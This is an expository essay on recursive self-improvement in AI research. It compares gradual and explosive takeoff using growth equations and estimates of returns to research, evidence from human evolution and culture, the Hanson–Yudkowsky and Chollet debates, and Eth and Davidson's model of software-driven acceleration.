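# Recursive self-improvement in AI research: gradual or explosive progress, and the limits set by chips and experiments

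## What recursive self-improvement means and when it would accelerate

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems, which then contribute more to the next round. Researchers already use AI for some of this work, including writing the code that trains new models, running experiments, searching for faster algorithms and helping to lay out chips. It is an open question whether this loop will give human research a steady boost or feed on itself until advances that would have taken years arrive in months, which is roughly what people mean by an "intelligence explosion".

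Authors disagree about how much of the work AI has to do before the term applies. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that some writers would apply it to any technology that helps to improve itself, and others only to a process with no humans involved. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, defines it widely, including cases where humans still do almost everything, cases where AI does everything, and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. The wide definition has the advantage of not assuming a particular outcome.

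### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to 1965 and I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, as it is often dated) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Those machines could then design still better ones, and so on.

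The premises imply a sequence of ever better machines, but not that progress speeds up, which an explosion requires. They leave open how much better each machine is and how long it takes to build. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, the next 110, then 115, then 117.5, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine designs a better one, yet none gets past 120. Or suppose the gains stay the same size but each takes twice as long to find as the one before. Ability then has no ceiling, but progress keeps slowing.

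This step may be difficult because an idea can be found only once, and AI researchers have already used up some of the easy ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the examples of deleting duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points to the same pattern in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where it has taken more and more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", recast Good's paragraph as a question about growth rates, asking what return a mind gets when it reinvests its ability in improving that ability. Most of the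 later literature tries to answer some version of this question.

### Three loops

How long one round of improvement takes, and what it uses up, depends on the thing that AI is improving.

In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and training methods while the stock of chips stays fixed. This loop needs no new factories, but it does need the existing chips, and electricity to power them, to run the AI researchers, test their ideas on trial runs (experiment compute) and train the next model, all at the same time.

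In the chip-technology loop, AI improves the design of chips or the process for making them, so that each new chip does more. Much of the design work happens on computers, but manufacturers still have to make the chips, and a new process can require new materials, test production, and new lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon.

In the chip-production loop, AI and robots make more chips of the same design. They build chip factories and the machines inside them. This requires land, construction, raw materials, power and enough robots, which must also be built.

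Improved software can be used in research almost immediately, whereas hardware gains usually require years of manufacturing and construction. This is why Chan and colleagues concentrate on software. In Ord's examples, an AI system could rewrite its own scaffold (the program around a model that supplies it with tools and instructions) in seconds, while designing a better method of pretraining, the long first stage of training, would take months, and designing a successor to today's most advanced lithography would take decades. The faster loops tend to be more limited in how much they can improve a system, though. Ord thinks it very unlikely that a fixed model would take off by repeatedly redesigning its own scaffold, because the scaffold is only a small part of what makes a system good at research.

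### What "gradual" and "explosive" mean

Linear growth adds the same amount every year (1, 2, 3, 4), while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year (1, 2, 4, 8), so the time a quantity takes to double stays constant. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, growth is faster than exponential. In the extreme case, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period, and the quantity grows without limit as a definite date approaches. This is finite-time growth, and mathematicians call the date a singularity.

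Ord retells a toy case of the last kind, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Computing speed doubles every two years until AI researchers, who run on those computers, take over the work of producing the next doubling. Their first doubling still takes two years, but they then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and the speed becomes infinite four years after they start. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to do this. The usual claim is that the curve could describe a long period of growth before some other factor takes over.

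Growth can also be faster than any exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next, then 30%, and so on, eventually reaching enormous values.

"Gradual" and "explosive" mostly describe how much progress happens in a given period. A takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, is gradual if it takes many years and sharp if it takes months or less. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" for AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use two thresholds for progress within a single year, more than three years' worth and more than ten years' worth at recent rates. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth to infinity in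 finite time. They call the weaker condition "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up while the supply of human researchers, chips and other outside inputs stays flat.

The shape of the progress curve doesn't determine how fast events happen. If AI help made research ten times faster and the speedup never grew, exponential progress would remain exponential, but Ord observes that the world would get a decade of progress every year. A curve can also bend upwards from an exponential so slightly that decades pass before anybody notices.

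### The research equation

To say when the loop accelerates, economists borrow a model that Charles Jones built in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Applied to AI software, and with a constant for the units left out, it reads:

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency, the amount of useful work that a fixed stock of chips does with the current software. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises, and L is the amount of research labour.

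The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for the loss from parallel work. With λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. With λ = 0.7, it multiplies the rate by only about 1.6, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some steps have to wait for others. The exponent β (beta) captures how fast ideas get harder to find. With β = 0, a team of constant size would improve A by the same percentage every year. With β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts that percentage to about 71% of what it was.

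So for any β above zero, the growth rate falls if the number of researchers stays fixed. Jones attributed the steady exponential growth of technology to continued growth in the number of researchers. To keep the percentage growth rate constant while A doubles, L has to rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ). The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research or r, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In terms of r, the required factor is 2^(1/r). With r = 1.4, each doubling of efficiency requires about 1.6 times as many researchers as the last. With r = 0.7, it requires about 2.7 times as many.

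If AI does all of the research, the number of AI researchers is the number that the chips can run. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many, so L doubles too. The next doubling of A then takes less time than the last if it requires only 1.6 times the labour, and more time if it requires 2.7 times.

In symbols, put L proportional to A. Then dA/dt is proportional to A^(1+λ−β). Divide by A to get the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate rises with A exactly when λ is larger than β, in other words when r exceeds 1. At r = 1 growth is exponential, and below 1 it tails off. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent 1+λ−β. His dividing line is also 1, but his values are not comparable with the others.)

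Whether r exceeds 1 in practice is an empirical question. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, but the ranges for two of them extend below 1.

### A worked example

Suppose β = 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it.

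| | r = 1.4 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.87 | 1 | 1.11 |
| First four doublings, in months | 6, 5.2, 4.5, 4.0 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6, 6.7, 7.4, 8.2 |
| Tenth doubling, in months | 1.7 | 6 | 15.3 |
| First ten doublings together, in months | 35 | 60 | 100 |
| All doublings together | about 46 months | no limit | no limit |

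The 46 months are the sum of a geometric series, 6 / (1 − 0.87), calculated with more decimal places in the ratio. In theory, A passes every finite level before month 47.

The three cases look almost alike at the start. In the first year, A doubles about 2.2 times with r = 1.4, twice with r = 1, and 1.9 times with r = 0.7. Identifying the right case from one year of data would require much more precise measurements than those AI researchers have. Ord notes more generally that behaviour near the border depends on very fine differences, while measures of AI ability are rough and noisy.

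An r of 1.4 also does not make for an explosion straight away. For the pace of progress to rise tenfold in this example, A has to grow 100,000-fold, which takes about 42 months. If the software has less room for improvement than that, the loop runs into the limit first, and the acceleration, though real, stays modest. A larger β with the same r gives a much sharper bend, because what counts for the bend is the difference λ − β. Chan and colleagues run the calculation with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is again about 1.4, and with a first doubling of 4.5 months. They get the tenfold speed-up in about a year and a half, after some 8.5 doublings, which is growth of about 360-fold. (A λ of 1.40 is odd in itself. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, which Ord and Tadepalli both rule out in their versions of the equation. I would be wary of any forecast that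 leans on the exact values.)

The value of r can also change over time. Chan and colleagues accept that it must eventually fall below 1, because physics limits how much software can get out of a chip. Nobody knows how far off those limits are.

### Rounds take time

The equation treats improvement as continuous, with each gain immediately contributing to the next. Real improvement comes in rounds, because a lab must design and train a model before putting it to work. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, and he proves that progress cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks to zero quickly. If every round takes at least a week, for example, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

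Training runs for the largest models can last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. In the example with r = 1.4, the sixth doubling takes three months. To keep accelerating after that, the lab would have to shorten its rounds or get more than one doubling out of each. It could keep improving a model after the main training run, and it could use more efficient methods that reach a given level of ability with less training. It is unclear how far either can go. Ord guesses that progress will be exponential at human speed, then faster than exponential while AI shortens the generation time, then exponential again but much steeper at machine speed, and will finally plateau. Progress could still be very fast in the two middle stages.

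### Substitutes and complements

The case for r > 1 as the threshold assumed that AI supplies all the labour and that research needs only labour. A bakery helps show what happens if either assumption fails. Butter and margarine are substitutes, because a bakery that runs short of butter can use margarine and still make bread. Bakers and ovens are complements. If there is only one oven, a second baker helps a bit, but a tenth has nothing to do.

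Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is above 1, adding more of one input can raise output without limit, even if the other stays scarce. The scarce input caps output if σ is below 1, however much there is of everything else.

Human work could be what limits progress. Tadepalli splits AI research into many tasks that are complements, some of which AI can do and some of which only people can. Suppose AI takes over 90% of the tasks and does them instantly. All the human researchers can then move to the remaining 10%, which get ten times as much human work as before. If research needs its tasks in fixed proportions (σ = 0), it runs ten times as fast, and extra AI researchers add nothing. With σ = 0.5, Tadepalli's formula gives a maximum speedup of 100 times.

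Automating 99% of the tasks raises these ceilings to 100 times and 10,000 times. Tadepalli shows that the acceleration can sustain itself without research ever becoming fully automatic, provided that the human share shrinks fast enough and efficiency rises fast enough. Neither can substitute for the other. If efficiency rises too slowly, the lab is spreading a fixed number of AI researchers over more tasks. Tadepalli objects to models with a single A because they treat ability as a headcount. Such a model would predict that enough first-year computer science students could produce better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

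The sceptical case in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) is a claim about which tasks will stay human. Recent training methods reward a model for answers that a computer can check, which explains much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics. Salvaggio argues that this gain doesn't imply that models are improving at the other tasks recursive self-improvement requires, such as choosing a hypothesis or noticing that an approach has failed. He cites an experiment in which AI agents tackled the questions behind unpublished machine-learning papers and their human authors graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but failed at the research. This is fair evidence that some of the work still needed humans in the summer of 2026, but one experiment can't show how fast the human share is shrinking, which is what Tadepalli's condition depends on.

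The other possible limit is computing power for experiments. The software loop by definition holds the stock of chips fixed, so the number of AI researchers grows while the computing power for testing their ideas does not. If cleverer researchers can make do with fewer or smaller experiments, the loop continues. If they can't, adding researchers does little to speed up progress, and r above 1 no longer guarantees acceleration.

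Better software reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a fixed size, but it also lets the lab train a more powerful frontier model on the same chips. If an experiment has to be a certain fraction of the size of the frontier run to be informative, the number of useful experiments the lab can run does not change. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu have tried to estimate σ for research labour and experiments, and such estimates depend heavily on whether experiments have to grow in this way. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed: researchers may learn little from small trial runs about what works at frontier scale, but they can already extrapolate some results from very small ones.

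## Human evolution and human culture as precedents

AI has not yet completely taken over AI research, so estimates of what better minds would add must rely on other evidence. Humans are the only species known to have developed science and technology, and both sides of the takeoff debate use human development as a precedent. They agree on most of the facts but disagree about how much of this development was due to better brains and how much to the knowledge people pass on to one another.

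### Brains, tools and population

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly five to seven million years ago, and human brains are now three to four times as large as those of chimpanzees. In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) estimate that the brain gained 56 billion neurons over about two million years, and it now has about 86 billion. At 25 years per generation, the average gain was 700,000 neurons in each of 80,000 generations, less than a thousandth of one percent of the present total.

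Tools also changed slowly at first. Early humans made the same basic hand axe for more than a million years. After the first farms appeared about 12,000 years ago, technology and population grew far faster, although brains did not get larger.

| | Change | Time taken | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the brain | 30 to 86 billion | 2 million years | about 1.3 million years |
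| World population since farming began | about 5 million to 8 billion | 12,000 years | about 1,100 years |
| World population, 1960 to 1999 | 3 to 6 billion | 39 years | 39 years |

The starting population is a rough estimate, and doubling the neurons in a brain is a different kind of improvement from doubling the number of people. Still, the gap is too wide for genetic change to have driven the recent growth directly. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) distinguishes "intelligence", an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", the more general ability to solve problems, for example with technology. Most of the growth since the first farms has been in techne.

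### Cumulative culture

Cumulative culture is knowledge that each generation learns from the one before and adds to, until it contains far more than any person could work out alone. Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard, did much to make it the leading explanation of human success. One of his examples is the explorer Isaac Strain, whose party got lost in the Darién forest of Panama. The men started with ample supplies and cooperated well, but they could not feed themselves in a forest where monkeys thrived, because nobody had taught them how to forage there.

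On this view, the large brain is mainly an organ for learning from others. Henrich and Muthukrishna describe a feedback loop between genes and culture. The more useful knowledge a group held, the more its members benefited from brains that could absorb it, even though large brains need a lot of food and make childbirth dangerous. Larger brains and longer childhoods then let the group hold more knowledge. Culture also improved individual thinking by supplying tools such as counting systems and fractions. This makes it hard to separate the contributions of brains and culture, because some of what looks like raw ability in a modern adult was learned.

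Henrich published a simple model of the process in 2004. Everyone in a population of N people tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation, say the best maker of fish hooks. The most common result falls short of the original by an amount a. Luck and experiment scatter the results around that, with a spread b, so that a few people do better than their model. From one generation to the next, the skill of the best maker changes on average by

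b · (ln N + 0.58) − a

where ln N is the natural logarithm of the population. Suppose that a is nine times b. The break-even population is then about 4,500. A group of 4,000 slowly loses the skill, and a group of 8,000 slowly improves it. Every doubling of the population adds the same amount, about 0.69b, so a group ten times as large is nowhere near ten times as inventive.

Henrich built the model to explain Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago and left perhaps 4,000 people on it. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had one of the simplest toolkits on record. Archaeological finds suggest that their ancestors once made bone tools and ate fish, but later stopped doing both. Henrich argues that the population was too small to maintain difficult skills.

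Other researchers dispute this. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that the complexity of foragers' toolkits depends on how risky their environment is, and that population size explains little. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the archaeological evidence does not support a general link between population and cultural complexity. The Tasmanians may have stopped eating fish because other food yielded more for the effort, in which case they lost nothing they needed. Both accounts fit the Tasmanian finds, so this one case can't settle the dispute.

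Modern societies provide better evidence. Henrich and Muthukrishna report work by Winkler and colleagues, who combined American patents with census data from 1880 to 1940. More populous counties produced more innovations per person, and the effect was stronger where the population was more diverse, as measured roughly by surnames. People with the same surname patented more in more diverse counties. To test whether the relationship was causal, Winkler and colleagues also used chance influences on immigration, such as which towns happened to get a railway line. This is good evidence that inventors depend on the people around them, though it comes from an industrial economy with schools, newspapers and patent offices.

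### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about AI takeoff in a series of blog posts, later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself enormously in a short time. Both discussed human origins repeatedly, because each thought the case supported his side.

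Yudkowsky starts from the observation that humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, yet only humans have landed on the Moon. A modest set of genetic changes therefore had an enormous effect. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he guessed that modelling other minds improved self-modelling, which helped make language possible, and that language created politics, in which cleverness was an advantage. He admitted that the order of these steps was speculation.

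Yudkowsky makes a more careful case in his 2013 report on returns to cognitive investment. If a chimpanzee-like brain only had to be four times as large to become human, he argues, evolution would probably have got there much sooner, because organs can change size quickly. So most of the difference must lie in how the brain works, its "algorithms". The change certainly did not need a brain a hundred times as large. This counts against the view that each fixed step in intelligence requires multiplying the hardware, which some people have given as a reason to think an intelligence explosion would fizzle out.

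Yudkowsky then considers the human brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's supply. Suppose a mutation let the brain do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking brought little benefit, natural selection would favour a smaller brain, and the saved energy would go elsewhere in the body. Instead, brains in the human line grew. He concludes that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable, and that returns to thinking were not falling sharply. However, people could never use these gains to improve their own brains. An AI that could rewrite its algorithms or move to more hardware should therefore improve along a steeper curve than humanity did.

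Yudkowsky concedes that all this gives very little quantitative information. The energy argument also has a problem, because it measures the brain's return in surviving children, and culture can produce that return. If each generation has more worth learning, a brain that can learn more is worth the energy it uses, even if it is no better at solving new problems. The growth of the brain therefore fits Yudkowsky's account and Henrich's equally well.

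After a live rematch with Yudkowsky, Hanson (2011) argued in *Debating Yudkowsky* that humans came to dominate mostly because of culture. Language had made human culture more precise and easier to pass on, and free hands and wide ranges had given people more use for it. In his view, culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, and large ones afterwards. Chimpanzees, below that threshold, couldn't copy what humans were doing or trade with them. Humans could therefore come to dominate without a great advance in brain design.

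He also pointed out that the first humans did not immediately support a larger population. Whatever was new about them let their population grow faster, and he thinks the same is true of farming and industry. In his view, all three changes helped innovations spread further and faster. Since most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements by many people, he doubted that one AI project could find an architectural insight powerful enough to overtake everyone else within weeks.

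Hanson's favourite test case was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools, a human-scale version of recursive self-improvement. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky attributed the difference between Engelbart and the first humans partly to "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round. A mouse makes a programmer somewhat faster but does not improve the programmer's brain.

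In its strongest form, Hanson's position is that learning to accumulate knowledge was a threshold a species can cross only once, so AI has no equivalent leap ahead of it. Yudkowsky took this seriously but replied that humans may have only just crossed the threshold, since people need years to teach a skill, whereas an AI could transfer a complete skill to thousands of copies. He acknowledged that going from no accumulation to a little might matter more than going from a little to a lot, but pointed out that the printing press seems to have raised returns a great deal long after people had speech and writing. Neither of them had a way to measure how far past the threshold humanity is, and it can't be determined from growth records alone.

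According to Yudkowsky, Hanson expected AI to eventually shorten the world economy's doubling time to between a month and a year. But Hanson rejected the idea that a single project would pull far ahead of all the others. An explosion, by the definitions in use today, could still happen in a world of many competing AI developers.

Large language models have since provided some evidence for each side. Hanson wrote in 2011 that the abilities of future superintelligences would come mainly from mental content and computing power, and developers have made models capable by training them on vast amounts of text with vast numbers of chips. But the same few architectures work across language, code and mathematics, which is closer to Yudkowsky's expectation that general methods would matter.

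### What natural selection was selecting for

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for a slow takeoff, by which he meant that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. At recent growth rates, doubling takes more than twenty years. He thought the comparison between humans and chimpanzees was the best argument against his view. If an AI slightly below human level is about as useful in a laboratory as a chimpanzee, AI might add little to research until it suddenly adds a great deal.

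His answer is that chimpanzees are bad at science because natural selection favoured animals that left more surviving offspring, not animals that were good at science. The ability to do science came as a side effect of traits that helped individuals in other ways, and an ability that isn't selected for can easily appear late and abruptly. AI developers select for usefulness directly. They would make a system of roughly chimpanzee-level ability as useful as they could, so it would be very different from a chimpanzee.

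In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo divides this argument into two claims: human progress would have been less abrupt if evolution had selected for cultural ability all along, and AI developers will keep selecting for whatever makes their systems more capable. To examine the first, he asks whether simple changes to chimpanzees would make them much better at accumulating culture. One commenter on the post thought that such changes obviously exist, since humans came about somehow. There was also confusion about which side a "yes" would support. If such changes exist, steady selection for culture would have found them earlier and made progress more gradual. But their existence would also mean that a small change to a mind can have a very large effect, as Yudkowsky believes.

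The second claim depends on what developers can measure. A lab can raise a model's score on a coding test month after month while the model still lacks an ability the test does not cover. A change that happened to supply that ability could then have a sudden effect, as culture did.

Christiano's argument is strongest against a sudden jump. AI Impacts reached a similar view in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. The organisation found no argument that raised the chance of a large jump above the very low base rate for all technologies, though it considers the question open. Neither argument rules out smooth but accelerating progress. AI could be useful at every stage and still speed up research until a decade's progress happens in a year.

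### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, went further than Hanson in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky quoted and answered it point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet holds that a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. A newborn human brain placed in the body of an octopus might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up in the wild do not learn to speak. People with exceptionally high IQs do not have proportionally exceptional power over their circumstances. It takes a whole civilisation to build AI, so in Chollet's view a single AI could not build a greater one, just as a single person could not. He adds that science already improves itself, since its results help scientists do more science,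 yet its progress has been roughly linear because new bottlenecks keep appearing.

Yudkowsky's main reply is that the same reasoning would imply that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees, because chimpanzees also depend on their environment and even the cleverest of them don't build rockets. He also argues that differences between people are a poor guide to what a much larger brain could do, because all human brains, including Einstein's, have nearly the same size and design.

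The other reply is that a mind needs some experience to learn from, but this doesn't establish how much, whether three decades or three days. Yudkowsky's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It learned by playing against itself, without records of human games, and surpassed the accumulated knowledge of human players in three days. This refutes the idea that a single system can never outdo a culture. But Go is an unusually favourable case, because its rules completely describe the game and a program can play millions of games inside a computer. A program can't learn from self-play how a new drug behaves in the body, or whether a training method that works on a small model will work on a large one.

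Yudkowsky answers the claim that progress has been linear by pointing to world economic output, which has grown exponentially. He broadly accepts that physics and medicine have not sped up recently, and blames badly run human institutions. The research equation from the previous section offers an explanation less favorable to his argument: ideas have become harder to find, and more and more researchers have been making up for it. If that is right, the record of science shows strong diminishing returns, but it can't show what would happen if the number of researchers grew much faster than it ever has.

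The two disagree less than their language suggests about how much the environment slows progress. Yudkowsky guesses that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster might make progress only 50 times faster, and that giving today's researchers computers a thousand times as fast might speed them up by at most a factor of five. He has no data behind these guesses. He expects the rest of the process to cancel most of a gain in thinking speed, but still expects the remaining gain to be enormous.

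### How far the comparison carries over to AI

An apprentice needs years to learn a master craftsman's skill. A trained AI model is a file, so a lab can run thousands of copies that all have the original's knowledge and skills. In Henrich's model, this reduces the copying loss a to zero, and no skill disappears because its last expert has died. But identical copies also start without the scatter b, the source of every improvement in Henrich's model. The copies therefore have to learn different things, and the lab has to combine what they learn.

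More contact between copies of an AI model is not always better. According to Henrich and Muthukrishna, a population that is too closely connected can settle on an inferior solution because everyone adopts the early leader before the alternatives have time to develop. Their example is electric cars, which made up more than a third of the cars manufactured in the United States in 1900 but largely vanished from American roads after Ford introduced the Model T in 1908. A million copies of one model may have this problem more severely, since they share the same blind spots. But human groups combine their thinking poorly. Yudkowsky cites the chess match in which Garry Kasparov alone beat thousands of players who coordinated in an online forum. AI systems that exchange information faster than people can talk might combine their thinking better.

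Speed differs even more. A human generation takes about 25 years, while a large training run takes months. AI systems can also finish long chains of reasoning sooner. Yudkowsky estimates that a conversation kept up without a break for 150,000 years could contain about a trillion statements, one after another. A single processor in 2013 could perform a hundred times as many steps in a day, though each step was something as simple as a multiplication. He accepts that fast thinking doesn't help much where researchers are waiting for equipment, as astronomers do for telescope time.

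Learning also accumulates differently in biological evolution and AI training. In evolution, what an animal learns during its life dies with it unless others copy it, and the next generation starts again from its genes. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope thinks this explains the human jump, because any process that throws away billions of steps of learning after each generation will speed up sharply once learners can build on earlier discoveries. In AI training, developers adjust the model itself, and it keeps what it learns, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same jump.

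AI systems have also had human culture from the start. Developers train language models on much of what people have written about mathematics, chemistry and programming, including how to build AI. Early humans had to accumulate their culture almost from nothing, and their sudden advantage over other apes came from having it at all. If culture accounted for most of the human leap in ability, language models have already gained what it offers, and AI will not get the same gain again.

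AI systems have yet to add to this stock faster than people do. The body of human writing grows slowly, so once a model has absorbed most of it, further progress depends on new discoveries by people or machines. Yudkowsky's point about thresholds applies here, because AI systems that learn from one another's discoveries and pass on everything they have learned without loss would be doing something no human culture has done.

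Some early experiments have tested whether artificial learners can accumulate knowledge in this way. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Jonathan Cook and colleagues (2024) trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and gets rewards for good ones. Each new generation could watch an agent from the previous one and also explore by itself. In one version, agents kept what they learned only in short-term memory, and in another, training changed the network itself. The tasks included finding the right order in which to visit a set of goals and planning short routes between cities. When training balanced imitation with independent exploration, later generations outperformed both earlier ones and agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime. These were small networks on toy problems, so the result shows that artificial learners can accumulate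 knowledge across generations, but not how fast this would happen in AI research.

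## Eth and Davidson's model of software improving itself, and its successors

Human history yields no usable value for r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The record of AI research is much shorter but includes quantitative data. Eth and Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought, used that record to ask what would happen if AI could do every task in AI software research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. Later authors have kept their basic method and changed parts of it, sometimes reaching a different conclusion.

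### Estimating r from past progress

Eth and Davidson begin with a toy model in which artificial researchers each write one paper a month. At first the chips can run only one researcher, and it takes two papers to double the software's efficiency. Each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last (2, 3, 4.5), the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and all later doublings occur within 8 months of the start. Progress gets harder in both cases, but the number of papers required grows faster than the number of researchers only in the first.

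To see which case real software resembles, Eth and Davidson compare how fast efficiency has improved with how fast research effort has grown. They use the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort. If both have grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

Both rates are hard to estimate. OpenAI found that the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. The research group Epoch AI estimated 9 months for image recognition. The doubling time was 4 months for programs that play Go and 25 days for those that play the video game Dota, though these were measured over short periods. Language models matter most here, and Epoch AI estimated that their training efficiency doubled about every 8 months, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14.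 That estimate excludes improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompts. The price of running a language model of a given quality halved every 3.6 months, but cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins account for some of the fall. Eth and Davidson chose six months, roughly midway between these two figures for language models.

These figures measure only efficiency, and new abilities have probably done more than lower costs to make AI useful. Eth and Davidson include new abilities by counting a gain in ability as one doubling of software if it adds as much to research output as running twice as many copies would. This definition is reasonable, but nobody can apply it precisely until AI does the research.

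Tadepalli's comparison of published estimates lists a range of 1 to 4 for Eth and Davidson, with no central value. Davidson and Houlden's later report gives a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The comparison also includes work by Ege Erdil and colleagues on chess programs, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill on language models and computer vision.

| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range |
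|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several | none | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1, and only just.

### How fast and how far

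Progress would jump in speed before it began to accelerate. The compute that trains a frontier model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and in early 2025 Eth and Davidson expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. They guessed that efficiency might then double every one or two months instead of every six. But the first systems to match human experts might need thousands of seconds of computation to do what an expert does in one second of thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

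Eth and Davidson work through examples with r = 0.7 and r = 3. The table below shows results from the same formula for r = 0.7 and for Davidson and Houlden's central value and the two ends of their range, assuming the first doubling after full automation takes one month.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | 8-fold improvement in the first year |
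| 0.7 | 1.35 | 32-fold improvement in about 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | passes every finite level within about 9 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | passes every finite level within about 3 months |

The formula sets λ to 1, which leaves out the loss from parallel work and exaggerates the differences between the rows. With λ = 0.7, each doubling in the r = 0.7 row would take 23% longer than the one before, instead of 35%.

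So Davidson and Houlden's range includes both a slowdown that starts within weeks and an explosion that ends within a few months. Their two thresholds for size, three and ten years of progress within a single year, are also further apart than they seem. Eth and Davidson put current progress, including the contribution of new chips, at about six doublings a year. At that rate, three years of progress is 18 doublings, or a 260,000-fold improvement, and ten years is 60 doublings, or about a billion billion-fold. With r = 1.2, the formula reaches the three-year threshold after 8 months and the ten-year threshold about five weeks later. But the chips would be unchanged, and it is doubtful that better software could get a billion billion times as much out of them. Whether the ten-year threshold can be reached depends much more on how far away the limits are than on r.

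Progress can also pass the lower mark while it is slowing down. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.9 but the first doubling takes only three days. Software then doubles 30 times in the first year, about five years' worth of progress, and makes another 1.5 years' worth in the second. They use the example to argue that when r is below 1, progress over a whole year is very unlikely to be extraordinarily faster than it is today. But five years' worth of progress in one year is still fast, so an r below 1 does not guarantee a manageable pace.

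### The strength of today's loop

Eth and Davidson's model begins when AI does all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback loop from AI improving its own software could already sustain an acceleration while people still do much of the work.

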